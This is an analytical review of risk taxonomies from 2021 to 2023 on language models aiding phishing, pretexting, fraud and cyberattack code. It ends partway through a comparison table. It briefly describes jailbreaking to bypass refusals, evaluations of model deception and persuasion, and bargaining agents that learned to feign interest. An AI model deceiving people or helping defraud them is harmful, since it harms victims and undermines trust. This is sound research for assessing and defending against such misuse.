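# Language models in social engineering and cyberattacks: the risk taxonomies of 2021 to 2023 and the evidence since

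## What are phishing, pretexting and cyberattacks, and why did language models cause concern?

Language models are computer programs, trained on large amounts of text, that produce text or computer code in reply to a request. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere published taxonomies of the harms these programs might cause, including fraud, phishing and help with cyberattacks. The worry began before the taxonomies, because security researchers had known for years that the lies that work best usually take the longest to prepare.

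### Forms of deception

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, money or access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions in its glossary of security terms. The narrowest cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the broadest also include fraud and unauthorized access.

Phishing is social engineering through messages that pose as coming from a trusted sender. The definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry differ on the channel, but most involve an impostor. In generic phishing, every recipient gets the same message. For example, an email made to look like a large bank's might go to a million addresses and ask each reader to confirm their account details on a website, even though most of them have no account at the bank. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient.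 An accounts clerk might get a message that appears to come from her manager, mentions the trade fair he is attending that week, and asks her to look over an attached invoice.

Pretexting means inventing an identity and a situation that make a request seem legitimate, often over several exchanges. For example, a man might call a company's help desk, claim to be a new employee who lost his phone on a business trip, and, over two calls, persuade the staff to give him a new password. Pretexting overlaps with spear phishing, since the note to the accounts clerk also relies on a small invented situation, but the caller has to keep up his story while someone questions him. TechTarget notes that Verizon, the US telecoms company, now counts pretexting as a separate way into an organization and treats phishing as "asynchronous". Pretexting often happens by phone, and according to Help Net Security's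 *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the criminal groups Lapsus$ and Shiny Hunters popularized it as a first step in extortion.

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer system. Ransomware, for instance, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attackers often deliver malware through deception, although the software itself doesn't deceive anyone.

### Where the deceived person fits into an attack

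Security specialists describe an attack as a series of stages, from choosing a target to reaching the attacker's goal. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. A burglar follows similar stages when he looks for a weak house (survey), goes to the back door (delivery), forces the lock or uses a stolen key (breach), and searches the drawers (affect). A persistent attacker may repeat the stages several times, using what they gain from one breach to prepare the next.

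Deceiving people can help an attacker at more than one stage. During the survey, the attacker may use social media to coax details out of employees, such as who holds which job and when they are away. At delivery, the attacker can use an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. A password that an employee hands over can serve as the breach itself, because the attacker can then log in as that employee and use their legitimate access rights to reach other systems.

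Many attacks, though, don't require communicating with anyone. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Among those with a known entry point, 31% began with the exploitation of a software flaw, 16% with phishing, 13% with the abuse of login credentials and 6% with pretexting. So a tool that only writes better messages could help attackers with a substantial minority of breaches, and with many more if it also finds flaws or writes code.

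### Cheap and clumsy, or careful and slow

Attackers who want money have to earn more than they spend. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, writes this condition as E{G} > C, where E{G} is the average gain, counting failed attempts, and C is the cost, including finding victims and turning access into cash. Attacks differ in how their total cost grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, such as generic phishing, the cost grows more slowly than N, so doubling the recipients adds very little to it. In a non-scalable attack, such as well-researched spear phishing, the cost is proportional to N because every target takes fresh work.

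The extra work can make phishing much more effective. *Social Phishing* describes a 2005 experiment in which researchers at Indiana University sent harmless phishing messages to students aged 18 to 24. When the message seemed to come from a stranger with a university address, 16% of recipients entered their real university password on a fake site, compared with 72% when it seemed to come from a friend. The researchers picked students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, so the rates don't apply to people in general, and the university address made even the stranger's message more credible.

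Both groups in that experiment received the same wording, but using a friend's name quadrupled the success rate, a detail that the later debate about language models tends to overlook. The researchers had collected the friends' names from social networks with ordinary scripts. Part of the work of spear phishing is therefore research and impersonation, and some of that could be automated long before a program could write a decent paragraph.

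*Email Attacks* (2011), by the network company Cisco, compares the money involved in two sample campaigns. The first six rows below are Cisco's figures, and the last two come from dividing those figures.

| Cisco's sample campaigns | Generic phishing | Spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims | 8 | 2 |
| Value per victim | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Total value | $16,000 | $160,000 |
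| Cost of campaign | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | $14,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost per message | $0.002 | $10 |
| Cost per victim | $250 | $5,000 |

These figures are illustrations from Cisco, which sells email security, and they are shaky. The same white paper assumes a loss of only $400 per victim when it estimates the total taken through spear phishing. Cisco also uses the term loosely, to include messages sent to a group with something in common, such as the customers of one bank. But the figures illustrate why a tailored message makes sense only against somebody with a lot to lose. In this example, it is 250 times as likely to yield a victim but costs 5,000 times as much. If the two spear phishing victims lost $2,000 each, like the other victims, the campaign would take in $4,000 and cost $10,000.

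*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attackers who put effort into each target must ignore the vast majority of users, whose accounts aren't worth that effort. This may be why so many people with poor passwords come to no harm. Picking the right targets is also hard. If one person in 10,000 would prove profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the reasoning in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* implies that the attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000).

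The core argument about language models is that ordinary people would become worth targeting with tailored attacks if tailoring became cheap enough. Nearly every later version of the argument assumes that the cost of tailoring is mostly the cost of writing. The economics literature gives some reason to doubt this. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes advance-fee scams, which promise a fortune in return for a small payment, as starting with a cheap mass mailing, followed by slow manual persuasion once a victim replies. A program could in principle take over that persuasion because it is done in writing. But banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a route that nobody can undo. According to the article, the supply of mules limits this kind of theft, and better writing does not increase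 that supply.

### What a language model adds

A language model learns by predicting the next word in existing text. OpenAI's GPT-2, which brought the subject to public notice in 2019, learned this way from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a document, it continues in the same style and on the same topic, so it can write news stories, product reviews, letters and answers to questions. Later models learned to write computer code, which is also text.

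Attackers can use language models to write both text and code. Clumsy writing is one sign by which people recognize fraud, and fluent text removes that sign. A model can also write the tailored messages and replies that a person would otherwise have to write. If it can write code, it could help the many would-be criminals who lack the skills to write malware and other attack tools.

None of this shows how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers call the improvement in an attacker's success, speed or cost that comes from having the model "uplift". Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow, and researchers later built a formal framework for it. Attackers can already do harm without a model. The NCSC observed in 2016 that attackers of every skill level often turn first to ready-made tools from the internet, which keep working because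 so many organizations neglect basic precautions. A model that rewrites such a tool therefore provides little uplift.

### The 2018 forecast

The argument about cost appeared in full before any language model could have carried out the attacks it described. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which followed a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, set out how 26 researchers expected criminals and hostile states to use AI over roughly the next five years. They reasoned that AI systems are often efficient, meaning that once trained they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies will do the task many more times. More people can therefore afford a given attack and carry it out more often, and targets once too poor to bother with become worthwhile.

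Brundage and colleagues' leading example was spear phishing, which needs skilled people to identify a valuable target, research the target's contacts and write something plausible. They argued that if software took over part of this work, attackers might send tailored messages en masse and might not need to speak the victim's language. They also imagined chatbots that win a person's trust over a long dialogue, which amounts to automated pretexting. They added that people who don't have to deal with their victims may feel less reluctance to harm them.

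Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was thin. The best demonstration came from researchers at the security company ZeroFox, who had built a fully automated system that wrote tweets to suit a user's interests. The tweets got a high rate of clicks on a link that could have been malicious. Outside such experiments by defenders, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They warned that this lack of documented attacks was hard to interpret, because a victim usually cannot tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system produced a phishing email. They also cited a survey in which 62% of attendees at the security conference Black Hat expected attackers to use AI within twelve months.

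### GPT-2 and the staged release

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 14 February 2019) announced GPT-2 and said the company would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation of others online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and the automated production of spam and phishing content. The accompanying discussion is mostly about disinformation and does not analyse phishing separately.

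The model was erratic. It needed a few tries to produce a good sample, wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI nevertheless chose what it called a staged release, publishing a family of models from smallest to largest so that people could study each one before the next came out. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In May 2019, OpenAI released the second-smallest model, with 345 million parameters, and shared the two larger ones with selected partners.

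One of its reasons in May was that many others could already train a system about as capable as the 345-million-parameter version. This was a marginal-risk argument, made before the term was common in this debate. It also shows that the method does little more than gain time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later survey of release methods, reports that all four sizes were out within nine months, that the policy set off a debate, and that some researchers still recommend it. It also describes a 2022 case in which Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model's files leaked 12 days later.

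### The misuse section of the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's researchers took up misuse again in 2020, in the paper that introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Section 6.1 is short, but it treats attackers more carefully than anything OpenAI published with the GPT-2 announcement. It draws on security risk assessment to discuss possible misuses, the people who might attempt them, and their incentives.

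"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, lists phishing and "social engineering pretexting" among the model's potential misuses, along with misinformation, spam, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and fraudulent essay writing. Many of these activities depend on people to write good enough text, so a model that writes well could lower the barrier to entry and make existing operations more effective. GPT-3 could already produce several paragraphs that readers found hard to distinguish from human writing, which the paper called a concerning milestone.

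They then looked for signs of misuse. To detect it among attackers of low and moderate skill, they monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation, malware and computer fraud. Talk of misusing language models had surged after GPT-2 appeared in spring 2019, but they had since found fewer experiments and no successful deployments. Discussion also rose and fell with media coverage, which suggests curiosity more than use. They judged that the threat from these groups was not immediate, though a large improvement in reliability could change that.

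The most capable groups, which often work for states, do not discuss their operations on open forums, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no discernible change in the relevant operations since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth a serious investment, since nobody had shown convincingly that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what the models wrote about were immature. This evidence is weaker than the forum study. The analysts could have missed some use because, as Brundage and colleagues had pointed out two years before, an email carries no mark of who or what wrote it.

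The researchers wrote that phishing is popular with every kind of attacker because it costs little, takes little effort and yields a lot. A language model would probably make it cheaper still, but that would change little because phishing is already cheap. The larger gain ought to be in spear phishing and pretexting, where human time is the main expense.

Language models were too unreliable to deceive people without human supervision. The researchers gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time and produces nonsense the other 1%. Somebody still has to read everything to filter out the nonsense, which limits how far the operation can grow. Some nonsense does little harm to a generic phishing campaign, where all but a handful of a million messages fail anyway, but a single absurd answer may end a conversation with a caller who is using an invented identity.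 Unreliability was therefore most limiting for the kinds of fraud in which a model would save the most labor. The researchers suspected that AI developers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more.

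## How did DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 taxonomies classify fraud and cyberattack?

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in December 2021 (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and a mixed area for automation, access and the environment. It puts fraud and cyberattack under "Malicious Uses", along with disinformation and surveillance.

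The areas differ in how the harm comes about. If a model gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine because its training text contained many errors, that is a misinformation harm. If someone has the model write false claims about a medicine to push up a share price, that is a malicious use. The model might write the same sentence in both cases, so only the person's intention distinguishes them. This division is sensible for developers because better training data may reduce errors but won't stop deliberate fraud. It works less well for social engineering, which involves more than writing false claims.

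### How an entry is built

Each entry on malicious uses opens with a short exchange between a user and a model, invented to show what a harm might look like. A compliant reply is therefore not evidence that any model of the time could have produced it. The entry then has a label, either "observed", which means that the problem is well documented and needs a mitigation strategy, or "anticipated", which means that further work is needed to establish how likely the harm is and when it would be a serious concern. The rest of the entry describes the problem, gives examples from research or the news, and adds further considerations.

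Of the 21 risks, 11 are labelled observed and 10 anticipated. Malicious use is the only area in which all the risks, four in total, are anticipated. An appendix lists the evidence for each risk. It gives 11 references for social stereotypes, two for fraud and one for cyberattack code.

### The entry on fraud

The entry on fraud is titled "Facilitating fraud, scams and more targeted manipulation". In its invented exchange, a user asks the model to pose as a relative by email and get somebody's bank details, and the model writes a chatty message about a birthday present. A security specialist would call this spear phishing that is about to turn into pretexting. This entry and the one on cyberattacks refer to email scams, fraud and impersonation, but never use the words "phishing" or "pretexting", although the GPT-3 paper, which the taxonomy cites, had used both. As a result, the difference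 between generic and spear phishing is never named, even though the argument depends on it.

DeepMind's researchers concede that a model may not make scam emails cheaper to send, because mass mailing already costs so little. They expect the gain to come from more personal and convincing text, and from conversation. Most scams, they write, start with an automated message and switch to a human once the victim replies. A model that could handle the first few exchanges might pick out the gullible people automatically. If 500 people answer a mass mailing and ten of them would eventually pay, a fraudster who has to write to all 500 spends nearly all his time on people who will never send him anything. A program that narrowed the 500 down to 50, without losing the ten, would save him nine tenths of the work. Researchers studying the economics of cybercrime had already identified this sorting as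 a hard part of the business.

The next concern is impersonation. Someone could fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, on a particular person's past messages, then use it to ask that person's colleagues or relatives for money in a familiar style. It's unclear how much imitating the style would help. In the Indiana University experiment, a friend's name on a standard message was enough to fool most of the students. Style might matter more in a long exchange, where the victim has time to notice that the friend sounds odd.

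A model could also imitate the victim. The fraudster could test several messages on the imitation and send the real person the one that worked best. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to a known attack on neural networks whose workings are hidden. The attacker builds a similar network, finds inputs that fool it, and uses them on the original. Their main example is political campaigning, where a party could tailor its messages to individual voters. The entry also covers people who pass off a model's text as their own, such as in an exam, though this has little in common with the rest.

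### The evidence for fraud

To show that a model can predict one person's replies, the authors cite *Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017). They wrongly describe it as work on small language models trained on a person's chat history. Lewis's team, most of them at Facebook, paid crowdworkers to bargain in pairs over a few books, hats and balls. Each worker knew what the items were worth to them but not to their partner. The team then trained small neural networks on the resulting 5,808 conversations. The networks learned how people in general haggle in this game, not how to imitate a particular individual.

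The experiment is more relevant to trying out messages in advance. Before replying, one version of the system drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best expected result. The most elaborate version combined this planning with practice against another model. Against people, it averaged 8.0 points out of 10 in the deals it closed, while its human partners averaged 7.1. But it closed a deal in only 57% of conversations, compared with 77% for the simplest version, which only imitated human bargainers. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the elaborate version averaged 4.6 points and the simple one 4.7. Planning led to harder bargaining and more failed negotiations, which would also limit a scammer's earnings because victims who walk away pay nothing.

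The appendix's other evidence concerns fake research papers. The publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 papers in 2014 after Cyril Labbé, a French computer scientist, found that they were computer-generated nonsense. Such papers had got into more than 30 published conference proceedings between 2008 and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. They were produced with SCIgen, which three graduate students at MIT wrote in 2005 to test publishers' quality controls, according to Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014). SCIgen assembled papers at random and long predated GPT-2. The case is good evidence that some conferences accepted papers nobody had read properly. Weidinger and colleagues could only suggest that someone might use language models to build similar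 software, and that its output might be harder to detect.

Neither source measured whether a language model helps anyone extract money or information from a victim. The entry's argument is plausible and fits what was known about the costs of fraud, but in 2021 it rested almost entirely on reasoning.

### The entry on code for cyberattacks

The entry on cyberattacks also covers weapons. In its invented exchange, the user asks for a trojan, which is malware disguised as something harmless, to get into the Panama Canal Authority's computer systems. The exchange contains no code, only a note in brackets that the model supplies something that works or nearly works.

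They cover the problem in three sentences. They note that code written by models still needed a person to select and correct it, but argue that improved models might write simple programs with less and less help, and that people could use them to produce malware or software for autonomous weapons. They don't discuss how an attacker would choose a target, deliver the malware or move through a network afterwards.

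The appendix cites one paper for this risk, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. It cites the paper for a warning that shape-changing malware could become cheaper, but omits the paper's judgment that models at the time "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

The additional considerations include better evidence. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write fake versions of the reports in which security specialists share descriptions of attacks and software flaws. They mixed the fakes with genuine reports and asked professionals to tell them apart. According to the CyberWire's *Misinformation risk and the security community*, the participants, who had between five and thirty years of experience,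 rated 78.5% of the fakes as true and classified only 36.8% of all the samples correctly. The fakes also corrupted a database that automated defense software uses to analyze threats.

Weidinger and colleagues concluded that false reports could distract specialists from real vulnerabilities. In practice, analysts can often check a report against other sources before acting on it, so the 78.5% figure may overstate how many fakes would waste their time. Even so, this is the only experiment cited in either entry in which people judged text from a GPT model, and the text fooled experts. The experiment involved written deception and no attack code, so it would have fitted at least as well under disinformation or fraud.

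### Social engineering in the other areas

In DeepMind's taxonomy, the tasks in a single social engineering attack can fall under three different areas. An attacker who messages an accounts clerk while posing as her manager, for example, has to find out that the manager is at a trade fair, write as the manager would, and perhaps keep the clerk talking until she gives something away.

The authors classify the disclosure of private facts as an information hazard. They count leaks from a model's training text as an observed risk, since a South Korean chatbot called Lee Luda had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. A model might also infer facts that are not in its training text by comparing what it has on one person with patterns among others. The authors label this risk as anticipated, though researchers were already using people's posts to predict their political views, their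 age and even relapses into addiction. They clearly had attackers in mind, because the user in their invented example asks about a politician's personal life, and the stated purposes include bribery and blackmail.

The 2021 taxonomy also discusses malicious users in a neighboring entry on sensitive information, such as business or military secrets. GPT-2's training text included online discussions of code, some of which may have described unfixed security flaws, so a model might reveal weaknesses that an attacker would otherwise struggle to find. Exploiting software flaws is the most common known way into an organization in Verizon's figures, but the taxonomy covers it in this entry rather than the one on cyberattacks.

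Getting people to confide in a machine is classed as a human-computer interaction harm. The entry cites an experiment in which people disclosed more private information to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed like a machine, and adds that a chatbot could steer a conversation towards revealing subjects. It also cites the bargaining study again, because some of the systems learned, without being designed to, to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could later concede it. The main concern in this entry is a commercial product that collects too much about its users. If a criminal ran the same chatbot to collect the same details, it would count as fraud.

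The taxonomy sorts risks by origin because the origin often points to a remedy. A developer can remove private data from the training text, redesign a chatbot that seems too human, or refuse access to a criminal. But anyone who reads only the pages on malicious uses will miss the parts of a deception that the taxonomy covers elsewhere.

### What changed in 2022

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter version, presented in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It keeps the six areas, renaming two, and again lists 21 risks, but drops the invented exchanges. Observed risks now have a paragraph of evidence and another on mitigation, while anticipated risks get only a brief description.

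| Risk | Area | Label in 2021 | Label in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private facts | Information hazards | Observed | Observed |
| Inferring private facts | Information hazards | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Disinformation | Malicious uses | Anticipated | Observed |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | Malicious uses | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Code for cyberattacks | Malicious uses | Anticipated | Anticipated |
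| Exploiting users' trust | Human-computer interaction | Anticipated | Anticipated |

Of these six risks, only disinformation changed its label, which had been "anticipated" in 2021. Its new evidence paragraph mentions three items that were already in the 2021 version: machine-written fake news that readers couldn't tell from human-written fake news, a study suggesting that models may lower the cost of disinformation, and a college student who made headlines with fake news written by GPT-3. An overview table at the end of the 2022 paper adds one newer reference, on propaganda.

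A change in definition explains the move better than any change in the world. In 2021, a risk was classed as anticipated if further work was needed to show that it occurred in the real world. In 2022, a risk counted as observed once there was evidence of it in language models, so a convincing demonstration was enough. By that looser standard, the fake threat reports had arguably made the deception of security analysts an observed risk too, but the 2022 taxonomy kept it in the anticipated entry on cyberattacks.

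They also rewrote the two entries and swapped their order, so that cyberattack code now comes before fraud. The heading on code now refers to "cyber security threats" instead of weapons. They cut the fraud entry to four sentences about impersonation for identity theft, personalized scam emails, conversations kept up over several rounds, and cheating in exams. They removed the remark about cheap mass mailing, the automatic sorting of gullible people, and the rehearsal of messages on a simulated victim. The words "phishing" and "pretexting" still appear in neither entry. The bargaining study now appears only under human-computer interaction and the fake research papers are gone, so the fraud entry has no citations. That may be more honest than citing weak evidence, but a reader of the conference paper can't tell what the claim is based on.

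The overview table appears to misplace the Codex paper. It lists the paper, under the word "Cybersecurity", as evidence for human-computer interaction harms, but the main text cites it in the entry on cyberattack code, a risk described there as anticipated.

### The remedies, and the problem of intent

Malicious use begins with a person's decision, so most of the proposed remedies concern who can use a model. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues suggested responsible publication, regulation, and keeping models away from people who want to cause harm. In 2022, they called limiting and monitoring model use the primary method available against disinformation, and they recommended controlled access and monitoring for malicious uses in general. They placed much of the responsibility on developers, because few other groups could access the underlying models.

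A company can refuse customers or monitor what they do with a model only while it runs the model on its own computers. It loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the files and run them in private.

The other remedy is to detect and flag text written by machines. The 2022 paper cites an experiment with Grover, a model built to write fake news, in which the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. That result is encouraging for defenders who have the attacker's model, but a bank that receives a suspicious email may not know which model, if any, wrote it. Detecting machine-written text is also not enough to identify fraud, because honest businesses use language models to write letters too.

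Both papers themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that a request often doesn't reveal what the text is for. The 2021 paper gives the example of a user who asks for an email in the voice of a famous journalist, which could be for a parody or a scam. The 2022 paper makes the same point about disinformation and adds that finding out a user's intention might be impossible or might intrude on the user's privacy.

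The objection is stronger for fraud than for malware. Asking for a trojan reveals a good deal about a user's intent, but asking for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice doesn't reveal whether the invoice is fake. Monitoring is therefore weakest where the writing itself is ordinary, as in many scams. A company could look for patterns across many requests, but it would have to examine more of what its honest customers write.

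### What the authors left out

Weidinger and colleagues worked on the 2021 taxonomy from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They called it a snapshot and expected to update it as new risks became visible. Models were changing quickly, yet the evidence on fraud in the taxonomy's appendix dated from 2014 and 2017.

Neither taxonomy estimated how likely the risks were. The 2022 taxonomy defined an anticipated risk as one that nobody had yet observed but that seemed "sufficiently likely to merit attention". That could describe something almost certain to happen within a year, or a remote possibility with grave consequences. The taxonomies also didn't estimate how many people would lose money, or how much. They left out the benefits of language models, including any help the models might give defenders. Apart from the remark about cheap mass mailing, they hardly considered marginal risk.

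Finally, the taxonomies excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away, along with models that combine language with other data, such as images. The code entry therefore covers an assistant that writes a program for a human attacker, but not an agent that carries out the attack itself.

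## How did other risk papers up to 2023 divide the same harms?

DeepMind's researchers sorted harms by how they come about. They put fraud under malicious uses and the other parts of a social engineering attack under different areas. Other papers of the period sorted harms by the attacker's goals, the model's capabilities, the existing safeguards, the victims or the changes to society. The choice of categories affects who has to act.

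Suppose a fraudster learns that Martin, a colleague of an accounts clerk, is abroad closing a deal. The fraudster uses a language model to help him write to the clerk as Martin, answer her questions over several messages, and persuade her to pay an invoice into an account he controls.

### Sorting by the attacker's purpose

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) is a survey by more than 100 authors, most of them at Stanford. A foundation model, such as GPT-3, learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The survey defines misuse as using such a model as its makers technically intended, but to do harm. The false Martin fits this definition. The model writes polite, consistent emails, as intended, so the developer has no fault to repair.

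The survey analyzes misuse by the cost, quality and personalization of the content. For the fraudster, these are the time he spends on each reply, how natural it sounds, and whether it mentions the right deal. This analysis continues the 2018 argument about cost. It works better for propaganda than for fraud, because a propagandist has gained something once enough people read the text, whereas the fraudster still has to get the money. The survey's introduction does present misuse as a concern about disinformation.

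Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, looked at the same activity from the perspective of the organization under attack. They started from ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' known tactics kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Five academic groups each took some of the tactics and searched the literature for ways AI could help with them. In the journal version, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) drew on 225 papers to list 32 capabilities, which they sorted into seven groups by what the attacker is trying to do: automation, campaign resilience (keeping an operation going), credential theft, exploit development, information gathering, social engineering and stealth.

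Impersonating Martin belongs under social engineering, and finding out about his trip belongs under information gathering. If the fraudster ran the same scheme against hundreds of clerks at once, it would also count as automation, because the survey puts phishing campaigns there. Spear phishing and generic phishing are therefore in different groups, although better software could turn one into the other.

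The survey covers all kinds of machine learning, and the impersonation it describes typically involves cloning a voice or a face. Its findings on impersonation therefore apply only partly to a language model that writes emails.

### Ranking the threats

Mirsky's team also tried to establish which threats matter most, which DeepMind's researchers had not attempted. They asked 35 experts, 16 from universities and 19 from industry and government, to rate each capability from 1 to 7 on four aspects:

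- profit (P), the attacker's gain from using AI instead of other methods
- achievability (A), how easily the attacker can build and use the AI
- defeatability (D), how easily a defender can detect or prevent the attack
- harm (H), the damage to the victim

After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, they calculated a threat score:

T = H × ½(P + A) / D

The average of P and A represents the attacker's motivation. Dividing it by D gives what the paper calls risk, and multiplying by H gives the threat score. If the experts rate an attack at 0.8 for profit, 0.6 for achievability, 0.5 for defeatability and 0.8 for harm, motivation is 0.7, risk is 1.4 and the threat score is 1.12. The paper treats any score above 1 as a significant threat. If better defenses raised defeatability to 0.7, the score would fall to 0.8 and the attack would no longer count as significant.

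Impersonation ranked first and spear phishing second among the 32 capabilities, 19 of which scored above 1. Phishing campaigns also ranked high, even though the experts thought them fairly easy to stop. Mirsky and colleagues suggest they ranked high because a few messages get through even if 99% fail.

The formula is less exact than it looks. The paper says its risk term can be read as the likelihood of an attack, but a likelihood cannot be 1.4. The cutoff at 1 also depends on treating a point of harm and a point of defeatability as the same size, though nobody has shown that they are. Participants finished the 204-question questionnaire in about 30 to 60 minutes, or roughly 9 to 18 seconds per question.

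The panel was also small, and it included people from six of the seven institutions where the authors worked. The ranking also changed between the two versions of the paper. In 2021, exploit development was the most threatening group, ahead of social engineering and information gathering, and 24 of the 33 capabilities then listed were rated significant threats. In 2023, social engineering ranked first, followed by information gathering and exploit development. The same three groups ranked highest both times, which is probably as much as a survey of this kind can establish. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) concluded that the predictions about all three had come true.

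### Sorting by what the model can do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, in response to developers who wanted to know what to test before releasing a model. Many of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, but the list drops the division by intention that the laboratory's taxonomy had used. A criminal might exploit a model's ability to deceive people, or the model might deceive people without anyone asking it to, and the same test is relevant to both cases.

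The list's entry on cyber-offense covers finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, choosing what to do after gaining access, and evading detection. A separate entry, deception, includes impersonating a human and keeping track of what to withhold to maintain a lie. A third, persuasion and manipulation, includes getting people to do things they would otherwise not do. The false Martin needs deception and persuasion. He may also need some long-horizon planning, another entry, if the clerk raises unexpected objections. He needs no cyber-offense, although a police force might well record the case as cybercrime.

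Separating cyber-offense from persuasion is useful because the two are tested so differently. To test cyber-offense, a developer can give a model a flawed program and see whether it finds the flaw. A persuasion test needs a person for the model to persuade. Google DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. This is very different from getting a clerk to send money, but researchers can run the game without defrauding anyone.

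Shevlane and colleagues considered only extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the $80,000 per victim that Cisco assumed for spear phishing, it would take 1.25 million successful frauds to reach even $100 billion. They also required the harm to be very large relative to how widely people use the model, which makes it even harder for many small frauds to qualify. A developer who tests only for extreme risks could measure a model's skill at deception and still have no rule for ordinary fraud.

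### Safeguards, targets and society

Companies had meanwhile begun to train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and users had begun to get around the refusals. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023) covers both developments in a scheme with three parts: threats, which arise from what a model can produce; prevention measures, which are meant to stop those threats; and vulnerabilities, which arise because the measures are imperfect. A vulnerability can bring back a threat that a developer thought it had dealt with. For example, jailbreaking gets a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

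This scheme is helpful for malware, where a refusal is often the main obstacle. It is less helpful for the false Martin, who doesn't need a vulnerability because his requests look too ordinary to refuse. The evidence behind the scheme is also uneven. By Kleinberg and colleagues' own count, 27 of their 36 main scientific sources on threats had passed peer review, compared with 20 of 42 on prevention measures and only 3 of 15 on vulnerabilities. Their main example of phishing is a demonstration that produced emails addressed to 600 members of the UK parliament, and they point out that it didn't evaluate the emails quantitatively.

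A related scheme, which first appeared in 2023, sorts attacks by whether they target a model's user, the model itself or a third party (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, 2024). Someone who secretly alters a chatbot's answer to a doctor attacks the user. Someone who extracts private data from a model's training text attacks the model. The fraudster who emails the clerk uses the model normally and attacks a third party, so his emails count as phishing.

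The scheme also classifies attacks by the three properties that information security traditionally protects: confidentiality (only the right people see the information), integrity (nobody alters it) and availability (people can reach it when they need it). This works well when an attacker reads or changes someone's conversation with a chatbot. It captures little of the harm when a clerk sends money to the wrong account, since her employer may lose $80,000 without any secret getting out or any system going down. Derner and colleagues say only that attacks on third parties can affect any of the three properties.

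Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, took the widest view. After workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, they drew up seven categories for examining a model before anyone has decided what to use it for, including bias, privacy, financial cost and environmental impact. Five more, such as "trustworthiness and autonomy" and "concentration of authority", cover the model's effects on people and society.

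None of the twelve categories is named for fraud. The closest is probably trustworthiness and autonomy, because people who have been fooled by someone impersonating a colleague may come to doubt the real colleague. This loss of trust is a real harm that the other schemes barely cover, but a company trying to stop fraudulent payments needs a different starting point.

### One fraud, seven classifications

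The table shows where the false Martin belongs in each scheme. Where a paper does not discuss such a case directly, the entry follows from the paper's definitions.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the fraud belongs | What follows for a developer or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (DeepMind) | How the harm comes about | Malicious uses, under fraud; leaked facts about Martin are an information hazard | Limit access to the model and monitor its use |
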